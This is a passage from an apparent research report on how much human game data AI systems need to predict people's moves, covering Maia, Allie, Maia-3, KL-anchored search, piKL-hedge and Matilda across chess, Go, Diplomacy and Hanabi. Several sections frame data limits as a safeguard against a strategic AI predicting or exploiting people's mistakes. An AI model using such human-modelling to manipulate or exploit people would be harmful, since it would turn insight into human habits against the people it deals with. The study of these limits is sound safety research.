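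Building the distribution requires only the rules and the goal, not records of human play. The researchers trained a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy, rewarding it for policies that were both good and varied. They then sampled 50,000 policies and simulated one episode with each. A second network learned to predict the next action in these episodes from the actions so far. After training on thousands of simulated players with different habits, it could start to pick up a real player's habits.

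They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each episode lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 time steps. In all three kitchens tested, a self-play strategist and the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people no better than random guessing. The policy distribution used only human actions from earlier in the same episode, but it did nearly as well as an imitation-learned policy trained on other people's games.

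These results depend partly on how Laidlaw and Dragan scored the models. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well by predicting that people would stand still. With these actions left out, the ordinary Boltzmann model did better but still trailed the other two. The policy distribution remained close to the imitation-learned policy on log loss and was slightly less accurate. Laidlaw and Dragan also checked some of the policy distribution's settings against human play, so human data had a small influence on its design.

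If the result holds more widely, withholding human data before deployment may offer little protection against a system that can watch someone for a few minutes. But the method assumes people are close to optimal, and it works best when the same situations recur. A cook passes the same counter many times in three minutes, but a chess player rarely sees the same middlegame position twice, so a chess version of the method would have to recognise a habit across positions that look quite different. That would probably take much more data.

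### Predicting in new situations

The comparisons so far have mostly tested models on the kind of task that supplied their data. A system with little human data will often have to predict people in situations that its data don't cover. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested such predictions with data from 44 groups of people who had stated the guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a lottery. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 answers.

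One study compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods. When all four were trained and tested on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. Cumulative prospect theory, with four fitted parameters, had on average 1.06 times the error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A version with one parameter had 1.12 times the forest's error.

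Next, they fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided the model's error on the second group by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to that group. In 95% of cases, this ratio was below 2.62 for prospect theory and below 6.42 for the random forest.

To test whether the random forest had learned quirks of the first group that the second didn't share, Andrews and colleagues used data from 30 countries where people had answered questions about almost exactly the same lotteries. There the random forest transferred about as well as prospect theory, so its predictions transferred less well to new lotteries than to new people.

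To illustrate the problem, they describe a person who would accept $3 in place of a 50% chance of $10. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts $3 for every lottery, even one that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, for which no sensible person would accept less than $10. A theory with one parameter for risk aversion, fitted to the same answer, predicts a little under $11 for the second lottery.

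The random forest did worst when its training lotteries all had the same pair of prizes. Its error in those cases, estimated with a simple rule, was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times in the rest. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the difference between the methods. A thousand answers about one pair of prizes are therefore much less useful for training a flexible model than a thousand answers about many pairs, even though both count as a thousand decisions in a data budget.

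## Training on human games: skill levels and learning curves

A model with one or two parameters learns nearly everything it can from a few hundred human choices. Chess networks have millions of parameters, and researchers have trained them on tens of millions of human games. These networks predict human moves much better than engines do, and can predict them for players of a chosen strength. It is less clear how few games would be enough, because developers usually want the best accuracy and use all the games they can.

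### Predicting moves at a chosen rating

Maia handles skill in the simplest way, with a separate network for each of nine rating bands. Each network takes the current board and the last six moves by each side, and outputs a probability for every move. Leela would normally search ahead before moving, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a small search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. (A search held close to the human-trained network can help instead, as Jacob and colleagues later found.)

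Each network's accuracy has a single peak across player ratings, usually a little above the rating it was trained on. The network trained on 1300-rated players was most accurate on players rated 1400, and the one trained on 1700-rated players was most accurate on players rated 1800. The accuracy of the network trained on 1900-rated players fell from a peak of 52.9% to 46% on players rated 1100.

Even so, any two of the nine networks usually choose the same move. The 1100 and 1900 networks did so in 65% of positions, and networks closer in level did so in up to 79%. Much of what each network learned therefore applies to players of every level, but each has to learn it separately.

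Separate networks can also give erratic predictions as the rating changes. Tang and colleagues describe a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, which the 1100 network solved and the 1700 network didn't. Their Maia-2, a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, gave the checkmate a probability of 0.22 at a rating of 1100 and 0.45 at 1900. In a larger sample, Maia-2's probability for the best move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

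Maia-2 first turns the board into a set of features without using the players' ratings. A step called *skill-aware attention* then uses the ratings to set how much weight each feature gets, so the network can weigh the same features differently for a beginner and an expert. A version that simply attached the ratings to the features was about 1 point less accurate. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

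Maia-2 sorts ratings into groups, and its top group covers everyone over 2000, so it treats a good club player and a grandmaster the same. Zhang and colleagues avoided groups in Allie, which is designed like a language model but predicts the next move from the moves so far, rather than the next word from the words so far. Each move is one *token*, or unit of input, and two extra tokens at the start give the players' ratings.

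A separate token for every rating from 500 to 3000 would leave few games for each, and nothing would tell the network that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2500. Allie therefore learns only two rating tokens, a weak one for 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixes them for any rating *k* in between:

token for *k* = γ × (weak token) + (1 − γ) × (strong token), where γ = (3000 − *k*) / 2500

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.6, so the token is 60% weak and 40% strong. The rest of the network can respond to this mixture in complicated ways, so the predicted moves don't have to change at a steady rate as the rating rises.

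Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues released in 2026, mixes a weak and a strong vector in the same way, with end points of 0 and 5000. Its main novelty is that it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The network can relate any square directly to any other, and the position determines which squares it relates. For example, a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner only if the diagonal is clear.

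A network given a rating as input may still play below that level. When Allie chose moves from its predicted probabilities without search, it performed at about 1134 against opponents rated 1100, but only at about 2136 against opponents rated 2500. Players complained that it sometimes lost pieces in ways that strong players don't.

Human games also contain behaviour that has no counterpart in self-play. Allie learned to predict how long people think about a move, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the real times. It also learned when people resign, and would have resigned in 86% of the positions where the player did and in only 0.1% of those where the player carried on.

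### Foreseeing mistakes

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict when a player is about to blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and collected 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves.

Half of the moves in the test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network correctly predicted whether a move would be a blunder 67.7% of the time when it saw only the board before the move, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation of the position. Simpler models, trained on a subset of 3 million moves, reached 56.4% and 63.0%, respectively. The difference may be due to the type of model as much as to the amount of data.

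A crowd's behaviour was easier to predict. A network trained on about 1.1 million positions that had each occurred more than ten times predicted whether over 10% of the players who faced a given position had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test. Almost all of these positions came from early or late in the game, because middlegame positions rarely repeat.

### Where the gains in accuracy came from

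The papers on these models mostly use different test positions, but all of the models have been tested on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues chose for Allie. The positions come from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. None of the models used search in the results below.

| Model | Parameters | Human games in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
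| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in total | 12 million per network | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 169 million, rapid | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | unknown | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 91 million, blitz | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | blitz, 2023 to 2025 | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | blitz, 2023 to 2025 | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | blitz, 2023 to 2025 | 57.1% |

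Maia-2 trained on nearly twice as many games as Allie and did worse, so more data doesn't explain the ranking. One likely reason is that Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower than blitz. Tang and colleagues note that an 1800 rapid rating on Lichess means a noticeably weaker player than an 1800 blitz rating. Given a blitz rating, Maia-2 probably predicts the moves of someone weaker than the real player.

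GPT-3.5 had a similar handicap, because Zhang and colleagues' prompt misstated the players' strength by presenting the game as one between world champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. GPT-3.5 still beat both older Maia models, possibly because its input included all the earlier moves.

Earlier moves help predict a person's next move because people follow plans and because those moves reveal something about the player. A perfect player should need the history only for a few rules about repeated positions and castling. Monroe and colleagues' small network scored 55.4% when trained with the past seven board positions and 54.0% without them. Giving it the past 31 positions did not improve the score further. In the original Maia, recent history added about 3 points.

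These tests break down much of the 5.1-point difference between Maia-2 and the large Maia-3. The small Maia-3 without history is 2.0 points better than Maia-2, and neither uses earlier moves. Adding history gains another 1.4 points, and enlarging the network from 5 million to 79 million parameters gains 1.7. The first 2.0 points combine the effects of a better design and a switch to blitz games. No test separates the two, but replacing one part of the design, Maia-3's way of relating squares, with a standard method made the small network 0.7 points worse.

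The comparison between Allie and Maia-3 has a similar problem. The small Maia-3 nearly matches Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters, which suggests that its design is much more efficient. But its training games span 31 months and Allie's span one year, so the difference in data may explain part of the result. Nobody has published a version of Maia-3 trained only on Allie's games.

### Training on less data

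To measure the effect of data, researchers have to train the same network on different numbers of games and test it on the same positions. Tang and colleagues did this with Maia-2, training one copy on 169 million games and another on 21 million, drawn from the same source games as the original Maia's training data. The table compares both copies with the best Leela version in the same test. The last column uses the baseline-to-best scale, with Leela at zero and the fully trained Maia-2 at 100%.

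| Players' rating | Leela | Maia-2, 21 million games | Maia-2, 169 million games | Share of gap closed by 21 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 40.46% | 51.51% | 51.72% | 98% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 44.45% | 53.54% | 54.15% | 94% |
| Over 2000 | 48.69% | 53.16% | 53.87% | 86% |
| Average | 44.53% | 52.74% | 53.25% | 94% |

An eighth of the data was enough to achieve 94% of the improvement over Leela. The shortfall of half a point is smaller than the drop in Maia-2's score when skill-aware attention was removed.

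Tang and colleagues used the smaller copy to measure how much of Maia-2's improvement over the original Maia came from its new design and how much from the extra games. The best single Maia network averaged 51.39% accuracy on these players. The new design added 1.35 percentage points and the extra games added 0.51, so the team attributes 73% of the gain to the design and 27% to the data.

But this calculation uses one Maia network to predict players of every level, which isn't how Maia is meant to work. If you use the best of the three reported Maia networks for each group of players, the average rises to 52.43%. The new design then adds only 0.31 points, and the extra games account for 62% of the gain. The new design mainly let one network serve all levels, using 21 million games, while the nine original networks used 108 million between them.

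Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Allie. Halving its 91 million training games, while keeping the number of training steps the same, lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, or about 7% of Allie's lead over the best Leela network on blitz games. Training for half as long on all the games made almost no difference. Roughly doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by 0.3 points, and cutting the number to about a third lowered accuracy by 1.2. They conclude that the supply of human games is the main limit on Allie.

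Allie went through its training games about 40 times, so further passes would have improved it little. Similarly, in early work on Go, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reports that improvement on unseen games had more or less stopped after ten passes. Once a network has learned what its games contain, more computing power can't fully replace more human data.

Allie lost far more from a single halving of its data than Maia-2, which gained half a point over three doublings, or 0.17 points per doubling. Allie has 15 times as many parameters, so it can probably learn rarer patterns, which only show up in larger data sets. It also has to work out the position from the list of moves, while Maia-2 is given the board. The value of another million games therefore depends on the network trained on them.

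The amount of data needed to close the gap also depends on the players' strength. Human data adds most for weak players, whom engines predict worst, but the extra 148 million games raised Maia-2's accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points for players rated up to 1600, compared with 0.71 for players rated over 2000. The 0.71 figure is uncertain because the test had only 8,181 positions from the strongest group, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

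Monroe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the size of the network instead of the data. Making the network larger improved predictions of strong players several times more than predictions of weak ones. At low and intermediate levels, accuracy seemed to level off at around 50%. Their explanation is that weak players use simple ideas that a small network can learn, but apply them too inconsistently for any network to predict. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting them requires a network that can recognize what they see. If this is right, a limit on human data would do less to stop an AI from predicting ordinary players than from predicting experts.

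### What thousands of games can teach

The smallest training sets tested for Maia-2 and Allie contained 21 million and 45 million games, far more than any limit on human data that would seem strict. For smaller amounts, the best evidence comes from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021). They trained a network with the design of the smallest GPT-2, starting from random settings, on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 human games. Like Allie, the network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board.

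| Training games | Perplexity | Perplexity with hints about pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 23.6 | 15.9 |
| 50,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 200,000 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Each doubling of the data cut log loss by about 0.4 between 15,000 and 50,000 games, but by only about 0.2 between 50,000 and 200,000. The largest set, 200,000 games at roughly 70 moves each, contains about 14 million human decisions.

The last column shows that the network needed data to learn where the pieces were. In this version, some moves in the training games came with a hint, a label for the type of piece that moved, such as "knight". The test games had no hints. The hints contained no information about the people in the test, but they made it easier to learn where the pieces were. They lowered log loss by 0.40 with 15,000 games, but by only 0.04 with 200,000.

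So a network that starts from nothing uses many of its first human games to learn how chess works. A self-play network has already learned this and could use its first human games to learn how people play. Its learning curve should therefore start much lower, though these results don't show how quickly it would fall.

Much simpler models learn less, even when trained on more games. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, used *n-gram models*, which estimate how likely a move is from how often it followed the previous few moves in the training games. They trained one model for each of seven skill groups, on about half a million to 3 million games each, using the previous four moves as context. These models generally had the lowest perplexity on games from their own skill group, so even counting short sequences picks up some differences in skill.

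Zhong and colleagues also used the models to estimate players' skill. They found which of the seven models best predicted the first 16 half-moves of a game (eight by each side) and chose that model's skill group. This was right 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. An AI might therefore not need to be told a player's rating, since a few moves give it some idea.

But the n-gram models did not represent the board and could predict illegal moves. Their accuracy was lowest around half-move 50, in the middlegame, where the last four moves give little information about the position. More games would probably raise accuracy only slowly, because most middlegame sequences are new. These models also have a misspecification floor, because their form is wrong despite their very large number of parameters.

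Other results give a rough idea of how well networks predict moves after training on moderate amounts of data. The chess network that Jacob, Gupta and Andreas used to study inference budgets learned from about 6 million human moves, the equivalent of roughly 80,000 games, and predicted 42.1% of moves without search. In Go, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports about 57% accuracy after training on 144,748 games from the KGS server. Maddison, Huang and colleagues had reached 55% on expert moves in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), which they note matches the accuracy of a strong human amateur, ranked 6 dan.

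These figures aren't comparable with the chess results, because the two games differ in how many moves are plausible and how consistently people choose among them. They therefore don't show that 145,000 games of Go are as useful as Maia-3's entire training set. The Go players were also experts, whose moves even an AI trained without human data may predict fairly well.

### Why the results don't form one curve

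A single graph of all these results, plotting accuracy against number of games, would be misleading even if it included only chess. On the same kind of online game, Allie was almost 7 points less accurate for players rated 900 to 1100 than for players of mixed ratings. That difference comes entirely from the choice of test players, and it is 13 times what Maia-2 gained from eight times as much data. The choice of positions and the speed of play can also change the results.

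Comparing accuracy figures from different test sets can easily mislead. *Improving in chess is hard*, a 2025 blog post, describes a chess network built at home, with rented processors for the final training, that reached 55.57% accuracy. The post presents this as a gain of over 2 points on Maia-2's 53.2%, though it acknowledges that the two figures come from different test sets. Maia-2's accuracy drops to 52.0% on Allie's test positions. The new network may well be better than Maia-2, but showing this would require testing both on the same positions.

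In other cases, even the task is different. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) trained simple models on 5,000 games between players rated 1200 to 1600. Instead of the board, it gave the models the output of code that tracks opening advice from a chess textbook, such as controlling the centre, castling early and not moving the queen too soon. The models scored 80% to 84%, compared with 47% to 53% for a version of Maia retrained on openings. If 5,000 games really were enough to beat Maia by 30 points, a human-data budget would be close to useless.

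However, Skidanov and colleagues tested their models on an easier task than picking the player's move from all the legal ones. The models judged whether the player had chosen a given move, on data balanced so that half the answers were yes. Guessing is right 50% of the time on this task, but only about 3% of the time when a model has to pick from the whole list. A model that wrongly accepted 18% of the moves nobody played would accept about six wrong moves in a position with 35 legal moves, so its answers wouldn't identify the move the player chose. When the models were used to estimate how likely each move was, they couldn't match Maia.

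The study's textbook principles are another example of human knowledge that a count of games would miss, because a developer could write them directly into a system.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to find out how much human data a strategic AI needs would be to train copies of a self-play network on increasing numbers of human games and measure how well each copy predicts people. No one appears to have published this experiment. Maia uses Leela's design but not the weights Leela learned from self-play. Allie started from a network trained on text. The Diplomacy agent HumanDNVI-NPU trained on human games first and then through self-play.

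The existing curves give an upper limit on how many human games a developer with a self-play network needs, because the developer could always ignore that network and train a new one from scratch. Maia-2 closed 94% of its gap to Leela with 21 million games, so a developer who starts with Leela needs at most 21 million for the same result, and possibly far fewer.

Extending the curves downwards in a straight line doesn't give a useful estimate of how much smaller the dataset could be. If Allie lost 1 point every time its data halved, it would fall to Leela's level at about 4,000 games. If Maia-2 lost 0.17 points with each halving, it would still be 4 points ahead of Leela after training on a single game, which is absurd. The curve must get steeper somewhere below 21 million games, as Toshniwal and colleagues' curve does, but nobody has measured where accuracy on a standard test set starts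 to fall faster.

A self-play network may learn to predict people quickly. It already recognises threats, captures and weak squares, and much of human play consists of responses to these, so it might only need to learn which of them people notice. But self-play doesn't train a network to track anything that doesn't affect the result between strong players. The network might represent a bad move that tempts beginners in almost the same way as an equally bad one that nobody would consider. It would then have to learn the difference from human games, just as a new network does.

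The experiment would need fairly few new resources, because Leela's networks, Lichess's games and the code for Maia-3 are all public. Researchers could train copies of a Leela network on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more human games, and train networks of the same design from random weights on the same games. They could then test both groups on Allie's positions, reporting accuracy and log loss separately for each rating level. The difference in how many human games the two groups needed to reach the same accuracy would show how many games self-play had replaced.

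## Search tied to a human policy

A developer can also keep human data and strategic skill separate until prediction. A network trained on human games estimates how likely a person is to make each move, a search estimates how good each move is, and a formula combines the two. If the search can supply most of the skill, a small amount of data about people's habits may be enough.

### Combining habit and value

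The human-trained network is called the *anchor policy*, written τ. Let Q(a) be the value of action *a* according to the search. The method looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ), where KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The first part is the average value of the policy's actions, and the second is a penalty for departing from the anchor. The *penalty weight* λ sets how large that penalty is. To find the best policy, start with this candidate:

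π*(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of τ(b)·exp(Q(b)/λ) over all actions *b*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives Q(a) = λ·ln(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ·ln Z. Putting this into the first expression turns it into

λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*.

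Suppose that people choose between three moves with values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the anchor gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The formula gives:

| Penalty weight | Move worth 0 | Move worth 0.5 | Move worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (anchor alone) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| Near 0 (value alone) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

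With λ = 1, the search changes all three probabilities, but the first move is still the most likely, so only log loss could improve. The middle move becomes the most likely when λ falls below about 0.72, and the best move does when λ falls below about 0.46.

The odds of choosing move a over move b are the anchor's odds multiplied by exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ). If Q(a) exceeds Q(b) by λ, the odds are about 2.7 times the anchor's. If the anchor gives every move the same probability, the formula becomes the logit rule from earlier, with β = 1/λ.

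### Tree search with a human anchor

Leela and AlphaGo Zero both use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which already does something similar. The search builds up a tree of possible continuations over many rounds. Each round starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·τ(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after move *a*, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried that move, *N* is the total number of tries, and *c* is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, a network estimates who will win, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. At the end, each move's probability is its share of the tries.

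The second term is a bonus for moves to which the anchor assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. An unlikely move has to look very good to attract many tries. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) proved that the moves' shares of the tries approximately maximise value minus a KL penalty for departing from the anchor, with a penalty weight of about *c*/√N once N is large. Longer searches therefore depart further from the anchor unless the developer raises *c*.

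Tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(τ‖π), which gives a slightly different solution:

π(a) = λ·τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

The number α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with λ = 0.25, the three moves get 14.5%, 14% and 71.5%, so the worst move gets twice the probability it gets under the exponential formula. Jacob and colleagues report that the direction made little difference in their experiments.

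The researchers tested tree search on chess with the Maia networks as anchors, and on Go with a network they trained on professional games. Each search ran for 50 rounds. Values ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and their settings of *c* correspond to the penalty weights below. The table shows how often the top choice matched the human move.

| Players predicted | Network alone | λ ≈ 0.71 | λ ≈ 0.29 | λ ≈ 0.07 |
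|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search added 1.1 points for the 1900-rated chess players but only 0.2 for those rated 1100, and the best penalty weight was lower for the stronger players. This is likely because strong players calculate further ahead, so search captures more of what they do. The results for different speeds of play fit this explanation. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and around 2 points in the slowest games, where people have more time to calculate.

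The search improved the predicted probabilities as well as the top choice. For 1900-rated players, log loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418, which lowers perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13. The search also made play much stronger, and with λ ≈ 0.29, the version with search scored about 88% against the network alone in both games.

These results seem to contradict the finding by McIlroy-Young and colleagues that search makes Maia's predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's use of a standard chess engine's search settings. Those settings are chosen to find strong moves, not to keep the search close to human play. The last column of the table shows the same kind of damage when the penalty is weak. Accuracy fell 3.7 points below the network's own for 1100-rated players, but only 0.8 points for 1900-rated players.

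Zhang and colleagues also added search to Allie, with the number of search rounds proportional to how long Allie predicted a person would think. The average was 50 rounds. They adjusted *c* so that longer searches stayed as close to the anchor as shorter ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and a search with a fixed 50 rounds did just as well. The adaptive search improved predictions for players rated 2300 and above, who made up a small part of the test.

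Search had a much larger effect on Allie's playing strength. Zhang and colleagues ran several versions of Allie and Maia on Lichess, where the models played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search, 2318 with fixed search and 2528 with adaptive search. Across all levels, the average difference between Allie's performance and its opponents' ratings fell from 127 points to 49. A single missed tactic can lose a game, so two models can be about equally accurate on average and still differ by hundreds of rating points.

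### When everyone moves at once

Tree search doesn't work for Diplomacy, because all seven players move at once and the value of each player's orders depends on everyone else's. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed *piKL-hedge*, which adds an anchor to an older algorithm called Hedge. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The same network is the anchor.
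2. The algorithm simulates all seven players, drawing one set of orders for each from that player's current policy.
3. For each player, it calculates what every proposed set of orders would have earned against the orders drawn for the others, and adds the result to a running total. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates the value of the resulting positions.
4. It updates each player's policy using the totals and the anchor.
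5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for 512 rounds in these experiments, and outputs the average of each player's policies over all rounds.

The policy in round *t* is

π(a) ∝ exp[(η·V(a) + tλη·ln τ(a)) / (1 + tλη)]

where V(a) is the running total for *a* and η sets how quickly the policy changes. In later rounds, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and η cancels out. What remains is τ(a)·exp(average value of *a* / λ), the same formula as before, with the average value taking the place of Q(a).

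Jacob and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between this algorithm's final policy and the anchor is eventually at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. This holds for any number of players. They also proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither player could in the long run gain more than λ·ln(1/p) by switching to another policy, where *p* is the smallest probability in the anchor. If *p* is 1% and λ is 0.01, that is at most 0.046. Raising λ therefore guarantees a policy closer to the anchor but weakens the guarantee of good play. The guarantee of good play doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy.

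If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge converges to McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium. An anchor trained on human data adds information about which actions people favour for reasons other than value.

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy on 226 human games and playing strength in matches against six copies of the anchor. With λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted people as accurately as the anchor, with about the same log loss, and scored 1.4 times as high. So the search made the anchor stronger but, unlike in chess and Go, did not make it a better predictor, possibly because it looked only one turn ahead and might not have captured people's longer plans.

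With a much smaller λ of 0.001, piKL-hedge predicted people less well than the anchor did, but better than a search with no penalty. It also played better than the search with no penalty, averaging a score of 52.7% compared with 46.5%. A player only as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%. Staying slightly closer to human play therefore helped piKL-hedge win, probably because its opponents played like people and it expected them to.

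A similar method was also tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A policy trained to imitate humans predicted 63.6% of human moves. Search with a penalty of λ = 10 for departing from that policy had about the same accuracy, and raised the average score of a pair of such players from 8.8 to 15.2 out of 25. The values in Hanabi span a much wider range than in the other games, so a given λ has a weaker effect. With no penalty, accuracy fell to 25.3%, even though the search still used the imitation policy to simulate the rest of the game.

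### Adding an engine's evaluations

In all of these experiments, both the anchor and the values came from models of human play, so the results don't show what happens when the values come from a strategist that learned without human games. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests a system closer to that. Maia-3 lists its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish scores each one, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities.

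The formula above always adds Q/λ to the logarithm of a move's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Matilda's network instead learns from human games how much to add, so it can give the engine's scores more weight in some positions than in others. Before training, it adds nothing and its predictions are identical to Maia-3's. The list of 16 moves includes the move played in 99.7% of decisions by players rated over 3000.

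For these players' blitz games, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut log loss by 18.5%. Log loss fell by 11.6% for players rated 2900 to 3000, 4.2% for those rated 2800 to 2900, and 0.4% for those rated 2700 to 2800. Carlson supplied engine scores for blitz moves only at ratings of 2800 and above, so the small reduction below 2800 doesn't show that search stops being useful there. The results of Jacob and colleagues suggest that search can help predict considerably weaker players.

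Matilda also trained on games by top players, which could have improved its predictions even without Stockfish. To check this, Carlson trained two versions on the same games by players rated over 2800, one with engine scores and one without. The version without engine scores had only about 0.5% lower log loss than Maia-3. Adding the scores lowered log loss by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and 9.6% for players over 3000. Across all players over 2800, Leela's scores helped about as much as Stockfish's (3.3% against 3.4%).

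Carlson concludes that the gains come from search, not additional data, and the comparison does show that the extra games alone achieved little. But the final Matilda was trained on more data, including two more years of games by players rated over 3000, and it improved on Maia-3 by 21.9% for these players in blitz and rapid games combined. The smaller version with engine scores improved on Maia-3 by 10.1%. The two figures come from different test sets, but they suggest that learning to use the engine's scores well takes a lot of human data.

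A more basic worry is that some of the players secretly used engines. Engine scores would then predict their moves very well, but this would not be evidence about how people play. Computer accounts and players flagged for breaking the site's rules, mostly by cheating, made at least 76% of the original decisions above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, but some undetected cheats may remain.

Carlson's results for Go make it less likely that cheating explains the gains. In professional games from 2014 and 2015, before Go programs could beat the best players, adding search lowered log loss by 1.8%. In games from 2025, it lowered log loss by 2.2%, and the difference between the two periods is within the margin of error. Players in the earlier games could not have copied a superhuman program, so the search must have captured something about how they play.

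Adding search barely changed log loss for strong Go amateurs, raising it by 0.12% for one group and lowering it by 0.04% for the other. However, Carlson used different search methods for amateurs and professionals, which may explain part of the difference between the results for amateurs and professionals. In the professional games, the program searched each candidate move separately. In the amateur games, it ran one shared search that left about two-thirds of the candidates without a score.

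Engine scores improved some predictions more than others. In the test on players rated over 2800, the players chose Stockfish's top move about half the time. The table shows how the engine scores changed log loss.

| Move the player chose | Maia-3's top choice | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's favourite | Clearly worse than the best move | −41.3% |
| Stockfish's favourite | Sound | −21.4% |
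| Another move | Clearly worse than the best move | +3.8% |
| Another move | Sound | +4.2% |

Matilda is therefore better at predicting when a strong player will find the best move, and slightly worse at predicting the player's other moves. Many of those other moves are good, but they include all of the player's mistakes, so an engine's scores might add little to an AI's ability to foresee mistakes it could exploit.

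### Whether search can replace human data

The anchors in these experiments were trained on a lot of human data. Jacob and colleagues used Maia networks trained on roughly 10 million games each, a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games, and a Hanabi policy trained on about 236,000 games. Allie was trained on 91 million games. These results therefore don't show that an anchor trained on little human data is enough.

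Search also added much less accuracy than the human data had. In Go, Jacob and colleagues found that three networks from KataGo, a leading program that learns by self-play, matched 35% to 43% of professional moves. A network trained on professional games matched 57.8%, about 15 points more than the best KataGo network, and search then added 0.7 points. For Allie, search added 0.2 points, while Zhang and colleagues found that halving the training data lowered accuracy by a full point.

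This comparison may understate how much search helps, because a network trained on millions of games has already learned a lot about which moves are good. Search should help more when the anchor is weak, and the study of inference budgets offers some evidence of this. Its chess network learned from the equivalent of only about 80,000 games, and a fixed amount of search raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, to 43.6%. Maia gained less than that at every level, but the Maia networks reached 51% to 53% without search. The two studies used different networks and test positions, so comparisons between them are only rough.

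Under the formula, two equally good moves keep the odds the anchor gave them, whatever the value of λ. If an anchor trained on too few games predicts that people prefer the first move by two to one, when they actually prefer the second, search won't correct the mistake. A strategist can provide the moves' values, but information about people's habits and typical oversights has to come from human data.

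A poorly trained anchor also makes the penalty less effective at keeping a policy human-like. Suppose people play a certain move 0.1% of the time, but an anchor trained on little data gives it a 10% probability. A policy that always plays this move has a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 from the anchor, but ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 from real people. If the search rates the move highly, the penalty may be too small to stop the policy from choosing it.

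*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes solving this problem with an imitator that is deliberately pessimistic about what the person would do. It proves that, if the imitator is pessimistic enough, any policy within a given KL divergence of it is also within that divergence of the person's policy. But the imitator may give every action a very low probability, so that no policy is close to it. The system must then be able to refuse to act and ask for help, which it could need to do often if it has little human data.

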